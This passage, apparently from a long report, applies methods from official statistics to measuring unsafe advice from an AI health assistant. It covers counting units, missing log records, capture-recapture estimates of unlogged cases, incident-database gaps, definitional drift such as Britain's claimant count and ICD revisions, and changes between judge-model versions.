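| Phase two: relevance | Taxable income differs from what people live on | The scoring guide covers false statements but not missing warnings | Share of advice that doctors find dangerous but the guide counts as safe |
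| Phase two: mapping | A job title gets the wrong occupation code | The judge model misapplies the scoring guide | Share of an audit sample on which the judge model and doctors using the same guide disagree |
| Phase two: compatibility | Tax and benefit records disagree about whether someone has a job | A patient complains about advice that the judge model labelled safe, and the operator sides with the wrong one | Share of complaints that conflict with the label |

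The distinction between relevance and mapping errors helps the operator decide what to fix when doctors disagree with the judge model. The model may be misapplying the scoring guide, which is a mapping error, or the guide itself may be at fault, which is a relevance error. To find out which, the operator can ask the doctors to judge each conversation twice, once by the guide and once by their own clinical opinion. If their answers under the guide match the judge model's but their own opinions don't, the problem is in the guide, and a better model would not help.

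A missing record can also cause a wrong value, as it did with the dismissed woman. Suppose the logging fails halfway through a conversation and loses the one dangerous reply. The conversation is still in the log, so the count of conversations is complete, but the judge model labels the conversation safe.

### Messages, conversations, users or patients

A log of an AI system usually consists of messages, but few people are interested in messages for their own sake. Somebody has to choose the unit to count, and the choice can change the result by a factor of twenty. Suppose the health assistant sends 8,000,000 replies in 1,000,000 conversations in one month, and 6,000 of the replies are unsafe. Some conversations contain more than one unsafe reply, some users have several bad conversations, and some users ask on behalf of other people.

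| Unit | Total in the month | With unsafe advice | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies | 8,000,000 | 6,000 | 0.075% |
| Conversations | 1,000,000 | 5,000 | 0.5% |
| Users | 250,000 | 4,000 | 1.6% |
| Patients | 300,000 | 4,200 | 1.4% |

All four rates are correct, so an operator that wants to look good can quote the rate for replies and a critic can quote the rate for users. An engineer comparing two model versions has good reason to use replies, since the model produces them one at a time. Patients are the right unit for a health service that wants to know how many people it has put at risk, but they are the hardest to count. The log has no entry for a patient, so the operator has to construct patients from accounts and what people write, much as statisticians construct households.

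If the assistant's behaviour stays the same, the rate of unsafe advice per conversation will be about the same over a year as over a month, but the rate per user will be higher. A user with a 1.6% chance each month of getting unsafe advice has about an 18% chance of getting it at least once in a year, if the months are independent.

The app's design also affects the share of conversations with unsafe replies. If an update opens a new conversation whenever the user changes the subject, the number of conversations might double. The same 6,000 unsafe replies would then affect at most 0.3% of conversations instead of 0.5%, though patients would be no safer.

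Larger units are also harder to classify. Zhang gives the example of an enterprise made up of several legal companies in different industries. Statisticians usually assign the whole enterprise to its most important industry, so the industry totals for enterprises differ from those for companies. Similarly, a patient may ask about a headache and then ask whether two drugs are safe together. If the operator files the conversation under headaches but the unsafe reply was about the drugs, its figures will make advice on headaches look worse than it is and advice on drugs look better.

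### What the frameworks leave to judgement

None of these frameworks lets an agency add up the errors and say that a figure is, for instance, within 2% of the truth. Stats NZ's guide says it cannot offer a single measure of data quality, and the UN handbook describes a consensus among statistical offices that none exists. The UNECE task force set out to guide agencies in measuring the quality of administrative sources, but changed "measuring" to "assessing" in its title. UNECE reserves "measuring" for numerical results, and many things that affect quality, such as the relationship with a supplier, have no numerical value.

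There are also technical obstacles. The indicators have different units, so a delay in days can't be added to a share of duplicates. Errors interact, and some offset each other, as with the taxpayers. An agency may also know that an error exists without knowing whether it raises or lowers the result.

Some agencies have tried scoring the quality of records. The UK Statistics Authority published a framework for administrative data in the 2021 census of England and Wales, with a source stage and a data stage. According to *Quality indicators for representation in administrative data* (Shlomo and Kim, 2025), assessors rate every dimension on a scale such as "does not meet", "partially meets" and "meets", and can add up the ratings within a stage. The totals make sources easier to compare, but they do not measure how far a statistic is from the truth. A source could also get a good total while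 failing on coverage, which might be the only dimension that matters for a particular use.

Shlomo and Kim prefer to measure one dimension properly. They compare the make-up of the administrative data with that of a census or a high-quality survey. One of their measures is the index of dissimilarity,

$$\text{ID} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_h |p_h - q_h|$$

where *p* is the share of each group *h* in the records and *q* is its share in the reference data. Suppose 60% of the patients in the assistant's log are under 40, 30% are between 40 and 64, and 10% are older, while the shares among all the health service's patients are 40%, 35% and 25%. The differences are 20, 5 and 15 points, and half their sum is 20%. So a fifth of the patients in the log would have to be in a different age group for the two to match. The agency does not need to link individual records to calculate this, which makes it quick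 and avoids linkage errors.

The index is only as reliable as the reference data. Because it compares proportions, a log that lost every tenth patient in each age group would still get a perfect result. It also doesn't measure whether the judge model labelled the conversations correctly.

The frameworks do not specify how much accuracy an agency should give up for speed. UNECE notes that some users care more about timeliness than accuracy, and leaves the balance to professional judgement. The UN handbook tells agencies to weigh conflicting needs and serve the most important ones, but gives no formula. The job register shows how hard this can be. Zhang found that employers' late reports and corrections may take many years to become negligible. If an agency waited for all of them, its figures would be very accurate but might be years out of date.

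The health service faces the same choice on a shorter timescale. An overnight figure from the judge model may be very inaccurate and still be the best one for deciding whether to withdraw a faulty update the next morning. The service can wait several weeks for doctors to read a sample before deciding whether the assistant is safe enough to keep for another year.

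## Which cases are missing from a continuous record, and how can they be estimated?

Neither a judge model nor a doctor can assess a conversation that was never logged, so an operator has to ask how many cases are missing from its records and whether they are worse than the recorded ones. Coverage error is either undercoverage, where cases are missing, or overcoverage, where entries are duplicated or don't belong in the records.

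### The people New Zealand's records miss

New Zealand has no population register, so its statistical agency, Stats NZ, has to build a list of residents from other files. Its *Technical feasibility* (2024) describes the steps. Staff start with everyone who has a New Zealand birth registration, a non-visitor visa, or a tax number. They keep people who show "signs of life" in the previous two years, such as paying tax or using a health service, and then remove anyone who has died or who, according to border records, no longer lives in the country.

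Undercoverage occurs when, for example, a resident drops off the list after two years without contact with any agency. Overcoverage often comes from emigrants. According to Zhang's *On Modelling Register Coverage Errors* (2015), people who move abroad from England and Wales may not tell their doctor, and the patient register was more than 4% larger than the 2011 census population estimate.

Stats NZ estimates that its list falls short by around 2%. Compared with the official population estimate for June 2023, the list was 0.9% too small. The agency's target is 0.5%, because the figures are used for health funding and local elections. The 2% and 0.9% figures are both net, so missing people and wrong entries may partly cancel out, as they did in the list of taxpayers.

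The list is less accurate for small areas. It was 1 to 3% short in most districts and 5 to 10% short in a few. Young adults are a particular problem because many leave home without telling any agency. If the records still list a student at her parents' address, the university town has undercoverage and her home town has overcoverage, though the national total is correct.

The gaps grow when the agency adds people's characteristics to the list. Birth registrations and the electoral roll together would show, for about 90% of the population, whether a person has Māori descent. The other 10% are mostly people born overseas, so they are not typical of the rest. In one version of the list, which also uses old censuses, 18.8% of people have Māori descent, 72.0% do not, and descent is unknown for 9.2%. Leaving out the unknowns would put the share with Māori descent at 20.7%. Stats NZ instead estimated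 the missing values with a simple statistical model and got 19.7%, closer to the official 20.0%.

The available records still do not supply iwi affiliation, and a model cannot fill that gap without answers from similar people to learn from. Lilley (2026) argues in *Changing how we count* that dropping the 2028 census risks deepening inequities for Māori. But Lilley also finds that low Māori response had left the census itself incomplete, and that Māori-led partnerships had raised participation in some areas.

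### How a small gap can hide a large one

Suppose the health service's log is missing 20,000 of the month's 1,000,000 conversations, or 2%. Of the 980,000 logged conversations, 4,900 (0.5%) contain unsafe advice. The missing conversations all took place through a partner's app for recent immigrants, and 1,000 of them (5%) contain unsafe advice. The true overall rate is therefore 0.59%, close to the published 0.5%. But the log omits about one in six of the unsafe conversations and contains no data on the group at greatest risk.

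An operator that knows only how many records are missing overall cannot tell whether the logging failed at random, which would be harmless, or missed some groups more than others. It has to estimate coverage separately for each group that matters, as statistical agencies do for age groups, ethnic groups and districts.

### Estimating the cases that neither list contains

A second list can show roughly how many cases the first one missed. Biologists count animals this way. They catch and mark some frogs in a pond, release them, and later catch another batch. If a quarter of the second batch have marks, the first catch was probably about a quarter of all the frogs. This method is called capture-recapture, or dual-system estimation when statisticians apply it to two lists of people. *On the Estimation of Homogeneous Population Size in a Complex Dual-record System* (2014) credits ChandraSekar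 and Deming with first applying it to human populations, in 1949. American statisticians then used it to estimate coverage error in the 1950 census, according to *Generating contingency tables with fixed marginal probabilities and dependence structures* (2023).

Suppose that *N* cases exist. The first list contains *n*₁ of them, the second contains *n*₂, and *m* are on both. If being on one list makes a case neither more nor less likely to be on the other, the first list should contain the same share of the second list's cases as it does of all cases:

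$$\frac{m}{n_2} = \frac{n_1}{N} \quad\text{and therefore}\quad N = \frac{n_1 \times n_2}{m}$$

In one week at the health service, software flags 400 conversations as unsafe. Clinicians who later treat the users report 150, and 60 conversations are on both lists. The estimated total is 400 × 150 / 60, or 1,000 unsafe conversations. The two lists together contain 490, so an estimated 510 are on neither list.

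| | Clinicians reported it | Clinicians did not report it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software flagged it | 60 | 340 | 400 |
| Software did not flag it | 90 | 510 (estimated) | 600 |
| Total | 150 | 850 | 1,000 |

The overlap is small, so chance affects the estimate. Douglas Chapman's standard correction for small counts lowers it to about 990, with a 95% interval from roughly 820 to 1,170. This interval accounts for chance but not for errors in the method's assumptions, which can distort the estimate much more.

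### When the assumptions fail

The formula assumes that the lists are independent, that staff match their entries correctly, that neither list contains false entries, and that every case has the same chance of capture. Both lists must also cover the same population over the same period. The table shows how the estimate can change when one assumption fails.

| What goes wrong | Estimate | True number |
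|---|---|---|
| 80 of the flags were false | 1,000 | 800 |
| Clinicians mostly report what the software already flagged, so 120 cases are on both lists | 500 | 1,000 |
| Staff fail to match 10 of the 60 shared cases | 1,200 | 1,000 |
| Both lists catch obvious cases more easily than subtle ones | 769 | 1,000 |

In the first row, only the software raised the 80 false flags. Removing them leaves 320 on its list, so the estimate is 320 × 150 / 60 = 800.

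The failure in the second row is probably the most likely one in practice. If the service sends flagged conversations to clinicians for review, their reports will naturally agree with the software. An operator might take this agreement as proof that the software misses little, even though the clinicians have reviewed few of the conversations it didn't flag.

Stats NZ points out that missed matches inflate the estimate and false matches reduce it. An agency that accepts only near-certain matches avoids false ones but misses more true ones.

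For the last row, suppose 500 of the 1,000 unsafe conversations are obvious and 500 are subtle. The software flags 300 obvious ones and 100 subtle ones, while clinicians report 120 and 30. If the lists are independent within each half, 72 obvious cases and 6 subtle ones are on both. Using the totals gives an estimate of 400 × 150 / 78, or 769. Calculating each half separately gives the correct figure of 500 for each. Agencies therefore make separate estimates for different groups, though this works only for differences they have recorded.

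*Generating contingency tables with fixed marginal probabilities and dependence structures* notes that only one of the two lists needs to give every case an equal chance of appearing. A second list that doesn't depend on the log is therefore very useful. Suppose another 200 unsafe conversations took place through an app that sends no logs. The software cannot flag any of them, but the clinicians learn of 15% of all unsafe conversations, so they report 30 of these. Their list grows to 180, the overlap stays at 60, and the estimate correctly rises to 1,200. But if the app's users never see these clinicians, the estimate stays at 1,000, and nobody can tell from the figures that 200 are missing.

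### Why agencies run a separate coverage survey

Existing lists are rarely independent of each other, so agencies create a second list that is. Stats NZ has run a survey after every census since 1996. Interviewers visit a sample of households soon after the census and independently of it, and staff then look for the same people in the census file. The survey is small enough for staff to check doubtful matches by hand.

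The health service could do something similar by giving doctors a random sample of conversations without showing them the software's flags. If the doctors find 50 unsafe conversations and the software had flagged 20 of those, the software catches about 40%. If all 400 of its flags are correct, there were about 1,000 unsafe conversations that week. To find 50, the doctors would have to read about 11,500 conversations, a twentieth of the week's total, so the method takes a lot of their time when unsafe conversations are rare.

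Sampling from the log still can't find conversations that are missing from it. Census interviewers visit addresses, including those where nobody returned a form. The health service could do the equivalent by contacting a random sample of its patients, asking whether and how they had used the assistant, and then looking for their conversations in the log.

False entries make it harder to estimate the missing cases, because an ordinary coverage survey shows who is missing from a list but not which entries are wrong. Two lists provide only three counts: the entries on both, on the first alone, and on the second alone. Zhang shows that if both lists may contain false entries, the model has seven unknowns, which cannot be estimated from three counts. He concludes that an additional, independent survey without false entries is always necessary.

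Even with the survey, there is one more unknown than the data can determine, so statisticians have to add an assumption about how errors on the two lists are related. Of the assumptions Zhang compared, the safest in his simulations was that the error rate among entries on both lists equals the product of the two lists' overall error rates. Suppose one list has 1,000 entries, 50 of them false, and the other has 1,200, 80 of them false. The rates are 5% and 6.7%, and their product is 0.33%, or 3 false entries among the 900 that the lists share. In the simulations, this assumption never produced a larger error than ignoring false entries. A similar assumption, which multiplied the error rates among entries on only one list, made some estimates 38% too low. The choice matters because errors on different registers often have the same cause. For example, an emigrant who forgets to tell the doctor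 may also forget to tell the election office.

New Zealand's plans seem to conflict with Zhang's conclusion. Stats NZ is considering two administrative lists, one of them from health records, and does not expect to need a separate survey of who is missing. It intends to use border records to remove non-residents first, and its new annual survey to check whether the lists are independent. Good border records should allow it to remove many of the false entries that worried Zhang. But if some emigrants remain on both lists, Stats NZ will not be able to detect them from the lists alone.

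An AI operator can check for errors more easily than a statistical agency, which has to find out whether a person still lives in the country. A doctor can open a flagged conversation and judge whether the flag was right. The operator can have doctors check a random sample of flags and then reduce the first list to account for the wrong ones, although doctors sometimes disagree about what is unsafe.

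### Counting software faults and unlogged actions

Software engineers have used capture-recapture since at least the early 1990s. Two inspectors search the same program separately, and the overlap between their lists indicates how many defects neither found. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) sets out the three counts this requires: defects found by only the first inspector, by only the second, and by both. In a 2015 column for USENIX, an association of computing professionals, Geer applied the idea to undiscovered security flaws.

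The experiment closest to the problem of incomplete AI logs is Theodoro (2026), *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*. Theodoro studied AI agents, which carry out tasks by taking actions such as changing a record or sending a message. Theodoro replayed recorded sessions on a test system that kept a complete count of the actions, hidden from the estimator. Two ordinary logs recorded the actions as they happened, and the final state of the system was a third source, showing what the actions left behind. In the main runs, Theodoro shut down the components that carried both logs for 15 to 45 seconds. On average, 6.8% of a run's actions then appeared in none of the three sources.

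The estimate combined the two logs into one list and used the final state as the other. Its 95% interval contained the true count in 269 of 277 runs, and a typical estimate was off by about 4 actions out of more than 300. Theodoro planned 300 runs but excluded 23, mostly because of timing faults on the laptop that ran them. If those 23 are counted as failures, the interval contained the true count in 269 of 300 runs.

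Without the final state, the interval contained the true count in only 10 of the 277 runs. Both logs had lost records in the same outage, so their remaining records matched closely and the logs looked almost complete. The health service would make the same mistake if it compared two logs that pass through the same server.

Theodoro also simulated other kinds of loss. When the logs lost somewhat more of the actions that the final state could not show, the interval was barely wider than before but contained the true value only 19% of the time. When the agent could run many actions through one command that no log broke down, the interval contained the true value 76% of the time. The output gave no warning in either case. Because the estimate cannot reveal that its assumptions have failed, an engineer has to check them by studying how the logs work.

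These results come from one test system with replayed sessions, so they show that the method can work but not how often it would work elsewhere. The method may also be too imprecise to be useful. Theodoro cites a project that used several judge models to estimate the number of errors in labelled data. The project's intervals were valid but too wide to improve on a simple count.

### What AI logs leave out

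Some cases never reach any list the operator holds. A developer that agrees not to keep a business customer's data cannot examine those conversations later. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, so the developer gets no log of that use. When employees use personal accounts for work, that use is missing from their employer's log, though not from the developer's. Such gaps usually have innocent causes, but an operator may have an incentive to define the monitored population narrowly.

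Third-party applications split the record between companies. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* notes that signs of an incident may be spread among cloud providers, partner companies and application developers, none of which can see them all. Rao and colleagues list logging across distributed infrastructure among the difficulties of monitoring. For example, the health service might see its own conversations but not those in which a pharmacy's app uses the same model to answer the same questions.

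Published studies of AI use disclose some of their exclusions. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026) counted only people who had used a chatbot at least five times, which excluded the large share who tried it only once or a few times. This threshold suits a study of people who find the tool valuable, but it would be a poor basis for measuring harm, because someone who got bad advice on the first attempt might never return.

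*How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) draws on complete chat histories that people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan exported and shared for payment. The data omit people who mainly reach AI through WhatsApp, search engines or Google's Gemini. Participants came from a crowdsourcing platform and were young in some countries, with a median age of 25 in India and 24 in Pakistan.

*How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) used the same group to study the safety of health conversations. Donated histories could provide a second list, since their selection does not depend on the company's flags. But the donors are not a random sample, and if the company's software also works best on conversations like theirs, the overlap will be too large and the estimate too low.

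Users who never complain are also missing from the record. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* cites an analysis of incidents in generative AI cloud services, in which people reported 38.3% of the incidents and automated monitors reported the rest. Monitors alone would have missed many of them. But the figure covers only detected incidents. A patient who follows bad advice, recovers slowly and never connects the two will not appear in either group.

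Each gap needs a different second source:

| Missing cases | Where an operator or auditor could look |
|---|---|
| Customers whose data the developer does not keep | Totals that the customers calculate from their own logs |
| Third-party applications | Logs held by the companies that run them |
| Open-weight models | Surveys of users and records of harm, such as hospital data |
| Personal accounts | Anonymous surveys of staff |
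| Users who never complain | Interviews with a random sample of users |

### Incident databases and the news

Public databases of AI incidents may help fill these gaps because they do not depend on any company's logs, but they rely heavily on the news. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes six steps between a harm and a database entry. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise that AI caused it, record it, and disclose or report it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the case has to fit the database's definition of an incident. If half of the remaining cases were lost at each step, fewer than 2% would reach the database.

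Some incidents are also more likely to be missing than others. Reporters prefer surprising or controversial stories. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) found that only a very small fraction of the incidents in the media reach the AI Incident Database, almost all of them through articles in English. According to *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025), seven submitters supplied more than 70% of the database's incidents. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) warns that incident databases overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. A dramatic chatbot failure in the United States is therefore much more likely to be recorded than a credit-scoring system that quietly disadvantages people in a poorer country.

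Mengesha and colleagues show how large the gap can be. They looked at how often an AI system encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it, when an American user sought support. The AI Incident Database had 12 matching entries for 2025, only six of which described individual cases. The researchers' own estimate was about 4 million conversations, based on the number of American users, OpenAI's figure for the share of users whose conversations show signs of suicidal planning, and the share of replies that OpenAI judged undesirable. The estimate is rough because it applies ChatGPT's rates to every other chatbot and uses results from deliberately difficult conversations. Even if it is a hundred times too high, the database contains almost none of the cases.

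Incident databases can also have overcoverage. The OECD runs a monitor that uses AI to sort news reports into incidents. It groups articles within a four-day window, so a later article about the same event may be recorded as a new incident. Mengesha and colleagues found 77 matching entries in the monitor for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general stories about the problem, three individual cases remained.

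Mengesha and colleagues think the two databases draw on much of the same news coverage. A famous case will probably be in both, and a case that no journalist covered will probably be in neither, so estimating the total from the overlap between the databases would give a number that is far too low. A hospital's records or a random survey of users would be a better second list to compare with one of the databases.

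Where no independent list exists, an operator can give a range. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends bounds that widen as the share of unreported incidents grows. If 90% of incidents go unreported and a fifth of the reported ones involve medical advice, the true share could be anywhere from 2% to 92%. The health service's log lacks only 2% of conversations, so its range is narrower. If none of the missing 20,000 contained unsafe advice, the overall rate would be 0.49%, and if all of them did, it would be 2.49%. The upper end is five times the lower one because, when a harm is rare, even a small gap in the log could contain more cases than the log itself.

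## How can a real change be told from a change in what is counted?

A record that holds every case can still give a misleading trend if the counting rules change. Definitional drift is a change in what a statistic measures while its name stays the same. If the health service reports more unsafe advice in June than in May, the assistant may have got worse, or somebody may have changed what counts as unsafe. Britain's unemployment statistics have had this problem for decades.

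### Britain's claimant count

Britain counts the unemployed in two ways. One is a household survey that asks people whether they have been looking for work. The other, the claimant count, is the number of people claiming unemployment benefits. The claimant count comes from administrative records, so it changes whenever the government changes who can claim or how they do it. A government answer in Hansard (1986), the official record of Parliament, lists such changes with their estimated effects, including these:

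| Date | Change | Effect on the count |
|---|---|---|
| October 1979 | Claimants start attending the benefit office fortnightly | +20,000 |
| November 1981 | Men over 60 who have been on benefit for over a year get a higher rate | −37,000 over a year |
| October 1982 | Officials count benefit claimants instead of people registered at jobcentres | −190,000 |
| April to August 1983 | Men, mainly aged 60 and over, no longer have to attend a benefit office | −162,000 |
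| March 1986 | Officials compile the figures two weeks later and drop people who have stopped claiming | −55,000 |

The October 1982 change to the unemployment count had three parts. Leaving out registered jobseekers who claimed no benefit lowered the count by 135,000, and more accurate computer records lowered it by another 78,000. Including severely disabled people raised it by 23,000. So part of the fall corrected an old error, and the rest came from a new definition. To keep the trend usable, statisticians recalculated the figures back to 1971 by the new rules.

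People disagreed about how many changes had been made to the unemployment count. In Hansard (1988), a minister says that the method of calculation had changed only twice since 1979. A later government answer, in Hansard's *Labour Statistics*, gives nine changes of coverage with a noticeable effect. Radical Statistics, a British group of statisticians and researchers, lists 20 changes between 1979 and 1988. The totals differ mainly because the minister counted only changes to the calculation, whereas Radical Statistics also included changes to benefit rules. In October 1986, for example, the government introduced a stricter test of whether claimants were available for work. Officials still counted everyone who claimed, but the test reduced the number of people who could claim, and Radical Statistics estimated that it had removed 95,000 people from the count after a year.

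The survey can be used to check the claimant count. *Falling through the cracks* (Phillips, 2017), a briefing for the Resolution Foundation think tank, found that the two measures were close after the recession of the early 1990s and began to diverge around 1993. By June 2017 the survey showed about 1.5 million unemployed people and the claimant count about 800,000. One reason was that claimants had to do more to find work under Jobseeker's Allowance, a benefit introduced in 1996, and under later reforms. But the unemployed had changed too. More than 40% of them now had other support, such as a working partner or parents they lived with, up 13 percentage points from 1996.

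Phillips tried to isolate the rules' effect by comparing Great Britain with Northern Ireland, which paid the same benefits but did not adopt several of the reforms. If the reforms had discouraged many claims, the share of unemployed people who claimed should have fallen in Great Britain relative to Northern Ireland soon after each one. Phillips found no obvious divergence at those dates. A gap did open between about 2006 and 2016. Stricter penalties for claimants in Great Britain were probably one cause, but the two economies also fared differently after the financial crisis.

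Universal Credit, which began to replace several benefits in 2013, instead raised the count by requiring more people to look for work, including the partners of some claimants and people who had received only help with housing costs. In Newcastle, one of the first places to move all new claimants to the system, the count rose sharply from 2016, regardless of what was happening to local jobs. The ONS removed the count's National Statistic status in 2015 and dropped the count from its main labour market bulletin in 2017.

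The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) responded with a second series, described in *Alternative Claimant Count statistics*, which estimated how many people the count would have included in each month since January 2013 if Universal Credit had applied to everyone from the start. Newcastle's trend was much flatter in this series. But DWP published it quarterly instead of monthly and two months late, and assumed that everyone who would have to look for work under Universal Credit would claim it. DWP ended the series once 89% of claimants had moved to Universal Credit and the two trends had converged.

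### Coding the same deaths twice

The DWP had to model its old figures because nobody had applied the new rules to the old claimants. Statisticians who study causes of death have an easier task because they can reclassify old death certificates by the new rules.

They use the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which the World Health Organization revises to keep up with medicine. The United States moved from the ninth revision to the tenth for deaths from 1999. ICD-10 has about 8,000 categories where ICD-9 had about 5,000, and different rules for choosing the underlying cause when a certificate mentions several conditions. Anderson, Miniño and colleagues (2001), in *Comparability of Cause of Death Between ICD–9 and ICD–10*, used 1.85 million death certificates from 1996, about 80% of that year's total, with a cause coded under both revisions. A period or exercise in which the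 old and new methods measure the same cases is called a parallel run. For each cause they published a comparability ratio:

$$\text{comparability ratio} = \frac{\text{deaths assigned to the cause under ICD-10}}{\text{deaths assigned to the cause under ICD-9}}$$

For influenza and pneumonia, the ratio was 0.6982. Pneumonia is often the last stage of another illness, and under ICD-10 coders more often assign the death to that illness. For Alzheimer's disease, the ratio was 1.5536, because the ICD-10 category also includes deaths certified with less definite wording, such as "Alzheimer's-type dementia", which ICD-9 put in a different category.

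In 1998, under ICD-9, the United States recorded 91,871 deaths from influenza and pneumonia. In 1999, under ICD-10, it recorded 63,686, which looks like a fall of 30.7%. Multiplying the 1998 figure by 0.6982 gives 64,144, the number that ICD-10 would probably have produced that year. The real fall was therefore about 0.7%. The population had also grown and aged, and after adjusting for that, Anderson and colleagues put the fall in the death rate at 2.9%.

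The parallel run also let officials reconsider the new rules. The ratio for deaths in motor vehicle accidents was 0.8527 because ICD-10 required the death certificate to say that the vehicle had a motor. American officials decided that an accident on a highway or road was enough, and the ratio rose to 0.9754. The exercise also revealed errors in the coding software that affected the figures for tuberculosis and viral hepatitis.

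A comparability ratio has several limits:

- It can go out of date. Doctors wrote "Alzheimer's-type dementia" more often each year, so Anderson and colleagues thought the ratio for Alzheimer's, 1.55 on the deaths of 1996, was at least 1.69 for 1998 and might reach 1.9 for 1999.
- It may not fit every group. The mix of illnesses differs by age, sex and state, so one national ratio can be wrong for some of them.
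- It gives only the net effect. A ratio of 1.00 is possible even if many deaths moved out of a category, as long as equally many moved in.
- It depends on which records staff manage to code. The software rejected about a fifth of the certificates, and staff had coded only a few of those by hand in time for the study.

Coding software can also change while the classification keeps its name, which is the closest parallel to replacing a judge model. Before installing a new version in January 2020, the ONS ran it on 42,413 deaths from 2017 that the old version had already coded. Both versions used ICD-10, though the new one included later amendments. More than 98% of the deaths stayed in the same broad ICD-10 chapter, but deaths from infections fell by 19.8%, from 430 to 345, mainly because the software, under the new rules, more often attributed a sepsis death to an earlier illness. Deaths from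 diseases of the nervous system rose by 5.8%. The ONS sampled deaths from one week in each quarter so that winter illnesses would not distort the comparison, but the sample was too small for rare causes. The ONS codes a sample with both versions whenever the software changes, according to *Mortality Profile commentary* (2024).

Even 98% agreement between two judge models can be misleading, because most conversations are plainly harmless. The judges can agree on nearly all of them and still differ greatly on how many are unsafe.

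### Data drift, concept drift and definitional drift

Engineers use "drift" for several things, and Rao and colleagues list detecting it among the difficulties of monitoring deployed AI. Data drift is a change in the cases that reach the system, such as when more patients ask the health assistant about coughs in winter. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* uses a related term, distribution shift, for a difference between the data a system receives in use and the data its developers worked with.

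Concept drift is a change in the correct answer to the same case. If researchers discover that two common drugs are dangerous together, a reply that was acceptable in March may be unsafe in April, although neither the question nor the assistant has changed. Patients face a real danger in both cases, whereas with definitional drift they may be just as safe as before.

| What happens | What changes | Kind of change | How to isolate it |
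|---|---|---|---|
| The operator installs a new judge model | The labels on the same conversations | Definitional drift | Run both judges on the same stored conversations |
| The operator revises its usage policy or a harm category | Which conversations count as unsafe | Definitional drift | Apply both sets of rules to the same conversations |
| The developer releases a new version of the assistant | The replies to the same questions | A real change in the system | Put the same questions to both versions and use one judge |
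| The service opens to a new group of patients | The questions | Data drift | Compare the rates within each group |
| Doctors learn that a treatment is dangerous | The correct reply | Concept drift | Have doctors reassess old replies in the light of the new evidence |

Concept drift and definitional drift can be hard to separate. Once the danger of the two drugs is known, the operator will update its scoring guide. If it then applies the new guide to March's conversations, March's results will look worse, though the assistant gave the best advice available at the time. Both figures are useful. The figure under the old guide shows whether the assistant followed the medical knowledge of the time, and the figure under the new guide shows how many patients received advice that doctors now consider dangerous.

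A revised usage policy, like Britain's stricter test for claimants, can change both what is counted and how people behave. Suppose the service starts suspending accounts that repeatedly ask for lethal doses. Some of those users will leave and others will word their questions more carefully, so fewer conversations will meet the definition even if it stays the same. Applying both policies to old conversations cannot measure this change in behaviour, because the old users did not know about the new policy. The operator would need a comparison like Phillips's with Northern Ireland, which it could get, for example, by introducing the policy in one region a month before the others.

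### Splitting a rise into its parts

Suppose the judge model flags 2.0% of the health assistant's conversations in May. On 1 June the operator installs a new judge, which flags 3.0% of June's conversations. To find out how much of the rise is real, the operator runs the new judge on May's conversations, and it flags 2.8%. The rise then splits into two parts:

$$\underbrace{3.0 - 2.0}_{\text{total rise: 1.0}} = \underbrace{(2.8 - 2.0)}_{\text{new definition: 0.8}} + \underbrace{(3.0 - 2.8)}_{\text{real change or different users: 0.2}}$$

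So 0.8 of the 1.0 percentage points came from the new judge. The comparability ratio is 2.8 / 2.0, or 1.4, and the operator can multiply earlier months' figures by it to get an approximate trend.

The other 0.2 points may mean that the assistant got worse, or only that different people used it. To separate these, the operator can compare the rates within groups of conversations, here using the new judge for both months:

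| | Share of conversations, May | Share of conversations, June | Flagged in May | Flagged in June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about medicines | 20% | 25% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| All other questions | 80% | 75% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| All conversations | 100% | 100% | 2.8% | 3.0% |

In this example neither rate changed. The whole 0.2-point rise came from patients asking more questions about medicines, which the judge flags more often. If the flags are right, more patients received unsafe advice in June, so the operator still has a reason to act, but rolling back the latest update would not help. Age-adjusted death rates use the same principle. The method only works for differences the operator has recorded, so an unrecorded shift from simple to complicated questions about medicines would still make the assistant look worse.

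The operator can learn more by running the old judge alongside the new one for another month. If the old judge flags 2.0% of June's conversations, the rate hasn't changed under the old definition, and the extra 0.2 points come from conversations that only the new judge flags. If the old judge also flags 2.2%, the rise appears under both definitions.

Running the new judge on 10,000 random conversations from May would not be enough, because the margin of error on the 2.8% would be about 0.3 points, which is larger than the 0.2-point rise. With 300,000 conversations, it would be about 0.06 points. The operator also needs to have kept May's conversations. If it deletes them after 30 days to protect patients' privacy, it has to test the new judge within that time.

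### When a ratio is not enough

Of a million conversations in May, the old judge flagged 20,000 and the new one flagged 28,000, a ratio of 1.4. The new judge may have flagged the same 20,000 and 8,000 more. Or the two may agree on only 12,000, with the new judge dropping 8,000 of the old flags and adding 16,000 others. The ratio is the same in both cases, but in the second the two judges flag quite different sets of conversations as unsafe.

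Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, observed changes of this kind when they replaced one version of a judge with the next (this is not the Zhang who studied register statistics). They had old and new versions of three open-weight models score the same research proposals. The new version of Qwen was more lenient than the old one by about 0.3 standard deviations, although people often assume that newer judges are stricter. The new version of Mistral Small gave a single score to 93% of the proposals in the main pool. It still wrote specific comments on each, and checking only the average would have missed the fault. The change of version replaced 59% of the proposals in the top 30% by score.

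They distinguish three kinds of change, each with its own remedy:

| What the new judge does | What the operator should do |
|---|---|
| Shifts all the scores but keeps the cases in the same order | Convert the old scores to the new scale |
| Puts the cases in a different order | Score the old cases again |
| Gives nearly all cases the same score | Keep the new judge out of use |

A comparability ratio, a remedy of the first kind, can correct a monthly total but cannot show which conversations the new judge would have flagged. This matters if doctors review the most worrying conversations each month, because a new judge may select different ones. Zhang and Yang found that converting the scores corrected the average but accounted for less than 8% of the variation in how individual proposals' scores had changed. Giving both versions the same facts about a proposal hardly narrowed the gap, so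 the difference was not simply due to the new versions having more information.

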